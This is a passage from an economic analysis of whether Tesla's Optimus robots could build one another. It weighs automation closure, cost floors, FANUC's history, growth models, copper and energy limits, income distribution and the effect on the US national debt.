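old output ÷ (1 − share of the work that robots do)

If robots do 10 percent of the work, output can rise to 1.11 times its old level, and if they do 20 percent, to 1.25 times. Adding more robots would not raise it further, because people would already be doing as much of the remaining work as they could. Tesla can hire more people, as Musk says it will, but then the number of robots grows only as fast as Tesla hires.

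His guess also leaves out work at suppliers. If a third of the labour that goes into a robot takes place in Tesla's own factories, robots that do 20 percent of the work there do about 7 percent of the total. Output could then rise by about 7 percent.

The limit rises steeply as robots approach full closure:

| Share of all the work that robots can do | Largest possible output with the same human workforce |
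|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the same arithmetic in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) to argue that incomplete automation would do little to prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that by then somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks.

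His argument requires workers to move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. They can do that easily if those tasks are simple, but only slowly if the tasks resemble setting up a gear grinder, which takes years to learn. Twenty-fold growth is also only a little over four doublings. The economists Jones and Tonetti are more cautious because of what they call weak links. When a product requires many tasks, the remaining ones limit output even if the others become almost free. A shortage of roller screws would limit Optimus production in this way. Binder would reply that robots can work in the screw factory too. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long the last few tasks would take to automate, which neither a growth model nor an average of past automation can determine for a particular machine.

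### Would the cost "drop very quickly"?

Musk said the cost of Optimus will fall very quickly as the robots build one another. Replacing expensive human labour would lower the cost, but it would soon stop falling.

Let m be the cost of everything other than labour, L the hours of work needed to make a robot, and H the hours of work that a robot supplies in its life. An hour of robot work costs the robot's price divided by H, if upkeep is left out. A robot built by robots therefore costs

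cost = m + L × cost ÷ H

which rearranges to

cost = m ÷ (1 − L/H)

Suppose that m is $15,000, L is 500 hours and H is 20,000 hours. A robot built with human labour at $40 an hour costs $35,000. The first generation built by robots costs $15,875 each, and the second costs $15,397. After that, the cost stays just under $15,400 and cannot fall further unless m does, so almost all of the saving comes in the first generation.

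The saving would be far smaller if robots did only 10 to 20 percent of the 500 hours, as Musk guesses. The cost would then fall from $35,000 to between $31,200 and $33,100. A short working life would also reduce the saving. If each robot supplied only 1,000 hours of work before it wore out, even complete automation would cut the cost only to $30,000.

To make robots radically cheaper, robots would have to do the suppliers' work as well. Much of m is wages that suppliers and mining companies pay. If robots did most of that work, so that m fell to $5,000 and L rose to 1,500 hours, a robot would cost about $5,400. The remaining $5,000 in m would go to things that labour can't replace, such as ore, land and patents, and to the profits of companies that face little competition.

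Costs can also fall without robots building robots. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a cost of about $100,000 per humanoid when the industry made perhaps 10,000 a year. Todd assumes that every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, as happened with solar energy. A thousandfold increase in production would then bring the cost to about $11,000. Factories staffed by people could achieve that, so a cheaper Optimus would not in itself be evidence that Musk's loop had started.

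### Robots have been building robots since the 1980s

As early as 1981, Freitas and Zachary predicted that using robots to make robots would cut their cost dramatically. Cheaper robots would have more uses, demand would rise, and the extra production would justify more automation. They called the end result "superautomation".

Freitas and Zachary cited a real example, a plant that the Japanese company FANUC was about to open near Lake Yamanaka, where robots would make other robots almost without human help. FANUC expected the plant to produce robots and other equipment worth about $70 million in its first year with 100 staff, and $300 million within five years with 200 staff, perhaps using some of its own robots to expand. Freitas and Zachary reported that an ordinary factory with that output would have needed more than ten times as many people.

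FANUC's factories are highly automated. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots cast, press, machine and paint parts, and they carry out every step in making the amplifiers that drive the motors. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant where 13 groups of machine tools and robots cut robot parts for long periods with nobody present. *Direct input and output system* explains the material handling in a FANUC system designed to run unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days.

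Yet the number of robots never grew explosively. FANUC developed its first robot in 1974 and made its millionth in 2023, according to FANUC (2023). If the company had made 1,000 robots in 1981 and doubled its output every year, it would have made about a billion in 2001. When it reached its 750,000th robot, it was making about 8,000 a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750000th robot*.

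Its factories could have made 11,000 a month at the time, so FANUC left more than a quarter of its capacity unused. This suggests that it lacked customers rather than robots to do the work. Besides the robot arm, customers pay for engineers to design the workstation, program the movements and make the area safe, and robots in FANUC's factories don't make that work cheaper. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025 and that output was doubling only about every eight years.

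FANUC's robots also can't fully reproduce themselves. Workers still assemble some heavy units and machine-tool spindles alongside the robots, and other companies supply the chips and many of the precision gears. A welding arm bolted to the floor can't build a new factory either. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* says another robot business grew slowly even though its machines already worked, because the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, people had to maintain them, and profit margins were thin.

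A good humanoid could avoid some of these limits. If it could learn new jobs without an engineer, customers would not have to redesign their factories, and demand might be enormous. The same model could also work in a gear factory, on a building site and in a mine, which would raise closure in a way that FANUC's arms could not. FANUC's history is therefore good evidence that automating a robot factory isn't enough to start rapid growth, but weak evidence that fully general robots couldn't achieve it.

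### What if robots did everything?

The most detailed estimates are of how quickly machines could reproduce the whole industrial system if it were already completely automated. They don't cover how robots would become that capable.

Binder does this with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Steelmakers need ore, electricity and machinery, and machinery makers need steel. Von Neumann also found how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests all its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies his method to present American production methods. The rates below are for factories that run around the clock with realistic stoppages. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

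| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months |
| The economy pays for robots at $30,000 each, and for computers | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month to become useful, and buildings 6 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

Robots make up only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing version of this economy, while construction makes up about 20 percent and machinery 17 percent. Most of the effort would therefore go into copying the buildings and machines that the robots work with. This is also why a robot can pay for itself much faster than robots can multiply. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. At 3,500 human-equivalent hours a year, it would take 15 weeks. The owner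 could then order another robot, but the factory might not be able to deliver it.

In the series' own figures, making robot bodies and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, before accounting for delays and consumption. That is a larger effect than Binder suggests in writing that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. Growth would still be very fast compared with today's economy, which takes decades to double.

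Readers of the series questioned whether chip production could keep up. One suggested that it might become the bottleneck after a few doublings, because advanced chip factories are complex and slow to build. The author, who had not studied the chip industry in detail, replied that chips are a small share of the capital and that the economy could build more chip factories to compensate for the delays. But an average over 400 industries can easily hide a shortage in one of them. Tesla already expects to run short of AI chips unless it builds its own factory.

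Growth could be faster with different methods. Part 3 of the series finds doubling times of four to eight months if factories drop everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices and driver's cabs, and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Building a machine to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year. Some old methods would also become attractive again, because American factories in 1947 used more labour and less machinery for the same output. One engineer commented that making the machines five times smaller would cut the doubling time to about five weeks, since most industrial processes run faster at a small scale. Optimus would be too large for such a factory.

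Others have estimated similar or faster growth. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, also expected fully automated industry to double in about a year at first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, from the time a robot takes to pay for itself, that the effective robot population could double within months. It adds that fruit flies, duckweed and bacteria reproduce far faster, with one bacterium taking less than ten minutes. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. They imagine AI first directing human workers, then robots reproducing themselves, and finally machines that build things atom by atom.

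Biology shows that rapid self-replication is physically possible, but it is little guide to how fast Optimus robots could multiply. Bacteria copy themselves from common chemicals without a separate factory, whereas a humanoid needs rare-earth magnets, chips and hardened steel gears, each of which takes an industry to produce. The estimates based on present production methods are therefore more relevant to Musk's claim than those based on living things or on machines that nobody has designed.

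### Starting from today's factories

Even with perfect robots, growth would start slowly, because today's factories are set up to make many consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation about four. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Investment from the rest of the economy would bring this growth forward, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that it wouldn't change the long-run doubling time. Tesla's $45 billion could likewise help it start earlier, but wouldn't make robots multiply faster in the long run.

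Denain and Rivière study this early period and mostly leave out robots that build robots, since these would matter only once many capable robots were working. They count about 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 and find that output had been doubling every six months, though they warn that this pace is easier to sustain from a tiny base. If demand surges at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

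Gears are the main reason for caution. By one estimate, the world now makes enough precision gears for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. The shortage is of planetary and cycloidal gears. The same estimate puts production of strain-wave gears at about 12 million a year, five times what the figures reported from Musk's December meeting imply, so limits of this kind are uncertain.

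Todd is much more optimistic. He estimates that the world could make a billion robots a year within about five years by converting existing industry, above all car plants, which already handle a similar weight of material. Production would have to double every 3.8 months to go from 16,000 a year to a billion in five years. The fastest of the wartime examples that Denain and Rivière collected was American synthetic rubber, which grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling about every 5.4 months. Existing car plants give Todd's robots a head start that synthetic rubber lacked. But a comparison by weight leaves out the gears and roller screws, which car plants don't make in anything like the numbers required.

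Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, keep the two kinds of growth apart. They start from published scenarios in which human-run factories raise the number of humanoids from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. That would mean doubling every 18 months on average without any self-replication. They then add a separate term for robots that build robots. It becomes self-sustaining only when

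robots that each robot builds a year ÷ share of robots that retire each year > 1

In Zaccone and colleagues' full model, the number of robots built also changes as the robot population grows. If robots last three years, each would have to build more than a third of a robot a year to more than replace itself. In a deliberately extreme test where self-replication starts early, humanoids equal humans in number by 2050. Zaccone and colleagues present that result as a boundary case, not a forecast.

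### Are humanoids making humanoids yet?

Some companies have announced plans to have humanoids build humanoids. Apptronik and its manufacturing partner Jabil said in February 2025 that Apollo robots would work in Jabil's factories and might eventually help build more Apollos. Figure said the following month that its robots would help assemble others at its new California factory. Neither announcement included the share of the work that robots would do, which is the number that matters for closure.

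Zaccone and colleagues had no production data to fit the self-replicating part of their model, so they assumed how it behaves. Tesla hasn't published such data either. To show that the loop had begun, a company would have to report how many hours of human work go into each robot, both at its suppliers and in its own factory, and how many of those hours its robots have taken over. It would also have to report how long the robots last. A robot that only helps build other robots still doesn't increase their number if it wears out before doing the work needed to build one.

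## How far could robots expand the economy?

If robots could do almost all work, the Earth's land, energy and metals would probably let the world economy grow at least tenfold. An economy 100,000 times as large as today's, which Musk suggested to Patel, would need more power than the Earth receives from the sun, unless it used energy far more efficiently. Over the next ten years, though, the work that robots can't yet do limits growth more than land or sunlight does.

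### Can robots replace land, capital and enterprise?

Collison objected that labour is only one of the four factors of production, along with capital, enterprise and land. Robots can also supply capital, since they are capital themselves and could build more of it, such as machines, factories and power lines. Enterprise means deciding what to produce and bearing the loss if nobody buys it. AI could make those decisions, but the owners would still lose the money. Robots can't supply land, which for economists includes ores, water and other natural resources. They can only help people use it better, for example by building taller or mining poorer ore.

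How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use more of one input in place of another. If the elasticity is 1 and landowners receive 10 percent of all income, then

output = land^0.1 × (robots and capital)^0.9

Ten times as many robots and ten times as much capital would then produce about eight times the output (10^0.9). If the elasticity is zero, production needs inputs in fixed proportions, so extra robots add nothing once all the land is in use.

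| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the robots and capital | Output with 1,000 times | Landowners' share of income with 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times | 100 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 53 percent |
| 1 | 7.9 times | 501 times | 10 percent |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy could never grow more than tenfold, and most of the income would go to landowners rather than to Tesla. Musk's forecasts could therefore be right only if the elasticity is about 1 or more.

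History gives some support for that. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) estimates that owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income, a much smaller share than in the distant past. If resources had been hard to replace, that share should have risen as the economy grew. But the estimate excludes urban land, and no economy has yet grown a thousandfold on a fixed area.

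The economy could also use more land. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Built-up land could in principle expand almost 70-fold, but only by taking over farms and forests.

### Would copper run out?

Collison's other example was copper, which is used in motors, power lines and almost everything else electrical. A billion humanoids in operation by 2040 would require about 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year, or 6 percent of current demand, according to S&P Global's *Substantial Shortfall in Copper Supply Widens* (2026). If companies replaced a tenth of those robots each year, that would be 16 kilograms for each new robot, a high estimate for a machine that weighs about 60 kilograms.

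IT-Online, reporting on the same study, gives figures that put present mine output at about 23 million tonnes a year. If robot makers bought all of it, they could build

23 billion kilograms ÷ 16 kilograms = 1.4 billion robots a year

A million Optimus robots would need 16,000 tonnes of copper, less than a thousandth of what the world's mines produce in a year, so copper supply will not stop Tesla from running its Fremont line at full capacity.

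Copper could slow a boom in the whole economy, because the factories and power grids around the robots need far more of it than the robots do. If copper use grew in step with output, an economy ten times today's size would use about 270 million tonnes a year. At that rate, today's known reserves of roughly a billion tonnes would last less than four years. Miners would find more, and companies would recycle more, but supply responds slowly. S&P Global expects that even with more recycling, the world will need another 10 million tonnes a year from mines by 2040. Without significant investment, mine output could fall slightly.

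Companies can also replace copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium wire with the same resistance as a copper one weighs half as much but needs a cross-section about 1.6 times as large. The extra thickness is acceptable in overhead power lines, where utilities already use aluminium, but it is a bigger problem in Optimus's crowded forearm.

Rare-earth magnets would run short sooner. At two kilograms per robot, a billion robots a year would need two million tonnes of them, several times what the world makes now. Industry sources told S&P Global that magnets and battery metals are a critical bottleneck for humanoids.

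### Musk's solar arithmetic

Musk equated a millionth of the Sun's energy with about 100,000 times the world's electricity. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3.6 × 10^12 watts:

3.8 × 10^20 ÷ 3.6 × 10^12 = about 100 million

His figure is a thousand times too low. It would be right for a billionth of the Sun's output, so he may have mixed up a millionth and a billionth. He therefore understates both how much energy is available and how far away his goal is.

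Musk correctly told Patel that the Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. Generating 100,000 times as much electricity as today would take about twice the sunlight that reaches the planet, even with perfect solar panels. Land receives about 180 watts per square metre on average over day, night and the seasons, and good panels convert about a fifth of that into electricity. If they covered all the land on Earth, they would produce only about 1,500 times today's electricity.

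Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar ceiling by a different method. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold, although their figure for incoming sunlight is only about a quarter of what Earth intercepts.

Fusion or nuclear power wouldn't remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Using a hundred times as much, from fuels rather than sunlight, would add about 4 watts of heat to every square metre of the Earth's surface, which is about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

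Growth on the scale Musk describes would therefore have to happen mostly in space, as he says. He told Patel that rockets from Earth could launch about a terawatt of solar power a year, and that an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon, or "mass driver", could probably launch a petawatt, a thousand times more. At a petawatt a year, reaching a billionth of the Sun's output would take 380 years, and reaching a millionth would take 380,000. To reach either within a lifetime, robots would have to keep building more launchers and factories on the Moon.

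Energy is also an imperfect measure of the economy. The United States uses slightly less energy than it did in 2000, although its economy is about two thirds larger. Greater efficiency could let output grow more than the energy supply does. But a solar panel in orbit adds to the economy only if somebody values what its power is used for. A data centre in space can send its results to Earth by radio, whereas a factory in space has to find customers there or ship its goods down.

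Even very fast growth would take decades to produce such an economy. A 100,000-fold increase takes 121 years at 10 percent a year and 44 years at 30 percent.

### Why growth might become explosive

Economists who study AI often call growth explosive when world output rises by at least 30 percent in a year, about ten times the usual rate. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by growth this fast, will happen by the end of the century. They also cite Tom Davidson, who in 2021 estimated the chance at about 30 percent if AI became sufficiently advanced.

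Their main argument is that output could buy more workers. When people become richer today, they don't have more children, so the workforce grows slowly however much the economy produces. If AI and robots can replace people, companies can spend part of their output on more of them. Some of the new workers would do research, which raises productivity and pays for still more workers. The argument starts from

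output = technology × capital^β

where capital includes the robots, and β shows how much extra output more capital brings. New ideas get harder to find over time. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate as long as β is above about 0.68. In the example with land at 10 percent of income, β is 0.9, so a fixed supply of land would not by itself prevent acceleration if the elasticity of substitution stayed at 1.

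They also show that growth could reach 30 percent without any new technology. In this version the economy only has to save enough to build artificial workers quickly:

cost of replacing one worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

If the economy saves 20 percent of its income, the cost has to be below about $15,000. That is roughly the 2023 estimate for the cost of computer hardware with the processing power of a human brain, and hardware has become cheaper since.

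The estimate includes the cost of the computer but not the robot's body. A $30,000 robot that replaces 1.75 people costs about $17,000 per person replaced. Adding that to the cost of the computer raises the required saving rate to 34 percent. At $60,000 per robot, the rate would be 46 percent, slightly more than China saves and far more than the United States does. If robots wore out in a few years, the required rate would be higher still. Explosive growth therefore requires cheap robots, even if AI is almost free.

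Erdil and Besiroglu think one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth is that automating physical work, for example with general-purpose robots, may be slow. This supports Musk's view that AI can achieve only a limited amount without robots.

### The tasks that remain

The best-known argument for slower growth applies the problem of weak links to the whole economy. In a paper first circulated in 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that as machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them. More of the economy then consists of work whose productivity grows slowly, a shift known as the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. Aghion and his co-authors also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

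For example, suppose robots make half of everything people buy and increase that output by 30 percent a year, while people make the other half and increase it by 1 percent a year. The economy grows 15.5 percent in the first year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of output is 0.5, then after ten years robot output has risen almost 14-fold but total output has only doubled. By then people spend only 7 percent of their income on the things robots make, so the economy grows by about 3 percent a year.

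William Nordhaus argued in 2021 that rapid progress in computing can speed up the whole economy for long only if buyers shift their spending towards the things computers make cheap. He tested American data for signs of such an acceleration, and most were missing. The tests show that earlier computers didn't start explosive growth, but they predate the recent advances in AI, so they are weaker evidence about machines that can replace people.

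Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Yet American growth stayed near 2 percent a year, so a very large improvement in one input isn't enough to speed up growth.

The two sides get very different numbers partly because they make different assumptions about workers whose tasks are taken over by machines. The table applies formulas from both sides to a case in which machines do 90 percent of all tasks at no cost and people have to do the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu let people and equipment move to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, do not in this calculation.

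| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Output if nobody moves | Output if everybody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

In every row, the result is ten times larger if people move to other work. In practice, it would lie between the two cases and rise as people retrained.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with an elasticity of 0.3 and research that speeds up as machines take over more of it. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, American growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. Income would then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. The fast simulation starts with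 growth of 4.2 percent a year, but the American economy grew by about 2 percent in 2025, so it wasn't yet on that path.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor thinks even the fast simulation is too slow. Bayesian Investor expects automation to arrive sooner than Jones assumes, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040 as a result. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

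Past automation, including FANUC's history, is weak evidence about machines that could learn any job. Even with such machines, the gains could come late. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will speed up only after automation removes the vast majority of the weak links.

### Who would get the income?

Until now, machines have generally raised wages, because workers produce more with better tools and the tools produce little without workers. Trammell and Patel give the example of a third hammer, which is less useful than the first two because a person has only two hands. As investors buy more equipment, each additional piece earns less and the workers who use it become more valuable. That has helped keep the share of income that goes to owners of capital in rich countries between 20 and 40 percent.

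If robots can do everything that people do, adding more robots doesn't require more people, so robots can keep earning a return as they multiply, and nearly all income eventually goes to their owners. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* finds the same result in every standard model in which automation goes far enough.

Almost complete automation could have the opposite result, as the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations shows:

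| Tasks that machines can eventually do | Growth in the long run | Owners' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Explosive | Rises to 100 percent |
| A share that approaches 100 percent but never reaches it | Keeps rising slowly | Stays at about 36 percent |
| 97 percent | Falls towards 0.5 percent a year | Falls to zero |

In the last case, 3 percent of tasks need a human, and machines make everything else so cheap that people spend almost all their money on those tasks. In the simulation, the three paths are nearly identical for the next 75 years, so today's data cannot show which one the economy is on.

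Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If that share fell from 60 percent to 20 percent while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would more than triple. If it fell to 5 percent instead, total wages would drop by a sixth. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) ties the outcome to the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers, which measures how easily AI can replace them. When the elasticity is between 1 and about 3, more AI raises wages but lowers workers' share of income. Above about 3, wages fall too.

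Workers who do the same job as a robot could fare worse than these averages. If Optimus could do factory work for $5.70 an hour, the best case worked out earlier, a factory would have little reason to pay a person $40 for it. The worker would have to find a job that robots couldn't do, or benefit from cheaper goods.

Musk expects robots to make work optional, according to Fortune (2026). People who own few shares would need another source of income before they could stop working. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of household-owned public shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Inequality could therefore become extreme even if everyone's income rose. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent this, though owners could easily move new robot factories to countries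 that didn't adopt the tax.

Bond and Kremens (2023) favour a tax-funded basic income in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that Trammell and Patel's argument combines several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax on capital. Fast wear matters especially for robots because it leaves their owners less money to keep or reinvest.

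### Is double-digit growth possible within years?

Patel reminded Musk of his prediction that Optimus and AI would bring double-digit economic growth within years, and Musk said he thought that was right. No country at the technological frontier has sustained such growth in peacetime. China averaged about 10 percent a year for three decades while it adopted technology that richer countries already had. The American economy grew by more than 17 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, when the government put idle workers and factories to use in the war.

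Optimus alone would need enormous numbers to do it. The American economy produces about $31 trillion a year, so raising growth from 2 percent to 10 percent would take an extra $2.5 trillion of output in the first year. Suppose each robot adds $140,000 a year, the value of the labour it would replace in the best case, and everyone it replaces finds equally productive work:

$2.5 trillion ÷ $140,000 = 18 million robots

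Tesla would have to put that many more robots to work every year, and the number would rise as the economy grew. A full year's output from the Fremont line would add less than half a percent to GDP. Denain and Rivière's main range for yearly world production at the end of 2030 goes up to 3 million robots. Even if all of those worked in the United States and performed that well, they would add only about 1.4 percent.

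Software could contribute sooner, because companies can copy it without building a factory. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI could do unlimited amounts of all the work people do at computers, about a third of the economy by value, at no cost. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, output would rise by just under a fifth. Spread over five years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth.

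If everyone who had done that work became equally productive at the remaining tasks, output would rise by almost 80 percent, adding about 12 percentage points to annual growth for five years. So double-digit growth is possible without millions of robots, but tens of millions of people would have to change jobs within a few years, and they would need buildings and equipment for their new work.

### Would growth solve the national debt?

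Musk told Patel that without AI and robots the United States would "1000%" go bankrupt, and that nothing else would solve the national debt. He said interest payments now exceed the military budget, which is true if interest includes what the government pays to its own trust funds. Without those payments, interest came to about $970 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, roughly as much as defence spending.

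Economists usually judge a government's debt against the size of the economy:

next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + deficit before interest

At the end of that fiscal year, the government owed investors about $30 trillion, or roughly 100 percent of GDP. It paid an average interest rate of about 3.3 percent, and its deficit before interest was about 2.7 percent of GDP. If the economy grows by 4 percent a year, including inflation, the debt rises to 102 percent of GDP after one year, while at 10 percent growth it falls to 97 percent. The table continues the calculation for ten years and adds cases in which interest rates rise.

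| Growth, including inflation | Interest rate | Debt after ten years, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 3.3 percent | 120 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.3 percent | 74 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 percent | 108 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 127 percent |
| 10 percent | 12 percent | 149 percent |

The first row is close to the official forecast of 120 percent in 2036, published in February 2026 by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the budget. The second row supports Musk, since fast growth would considerably reduce the debt ratio even if the government kept running deficits.

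But interest rates would probably rise above 3.3 percent. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save, and companies would borrow heavily to build robots that quickly paid for themselves. The government would have to compete with those companies for loans. Trammell and Patel think interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5 percent. If rates reached the growth rate, growth would no longer reduce the debt ratio.

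Higher interest rates would affect the government's older debt only gradually, because it has borrowed for about six years on average. Growth that surprised investors would help the most, because the government would already have borrowed at low rates. If investors expected a boom, they would demand higher rates before it arrived.

Faster growth could also reduce the deficit, because it would bring in more tax and some spending wouldn't rise as quickly. However, the federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, which fall mainly on wages. If income moved from workers to the owners of robots, Congress might have to tax capital more heavily for the budget to benefit from the growth.

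Musk also predicts that prices will fall, which would make the debt harder to repay. He expects robots to produce goods faster than the money supply grows, according to Fortune (2026). The government owes a fixed number of dollars, so its debt would not shrink as prices fell. If output grew by 10 percent while prices fell by 6 percent, the economy measured in dollars would grow by only 3.4 percent, and the debt ratio would rise. The Federal Reserve could try to prevent this by creating more money. Musk also thinks money will eventually stop being relevant, which would make the debt irrelevant.

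Tax increases or spending cuts could also stabilise the debt. At 4 percent growth and 3.3 percent interest, the debt ratio would stop rising if they reduced the deficit before interest from 2.7 percent of GDP to 0.7 percent, or by about $600 billion a year. That would be politically difficult but wouldn't require any new technology. In the same interview, Musk argued that waste and fraud cost the federal government more than $750 billion a year. If he were right, eliminating them would be more than enough to stabilise the debt. Patel doubted the size of his fraud estimates, and Musk said that even obvious waste had proved extremely hard to cut.

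Many economists share Musk's concern about the debt, though not necessarily his remedy. In 2023 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that the United States had about 20 years to change course, after which no tax increase or spending cut could prevent some form of default. That could include default through inflation, because the country borrows in dollars and can create more of them.

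The country has reduced a debt of this size before, from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974. The economists Julien Acalin and Laurence Ball calculated that the ratio would have fallen only to 74 percent if the government had merely balanced its budget before interest and there had been no unexpected inflation or controls on interest rates. Growth at ordinary interest rates therefore accounts for well under half of the decline, and budget surpluses, inflation and cheap borrowing account for the rest.
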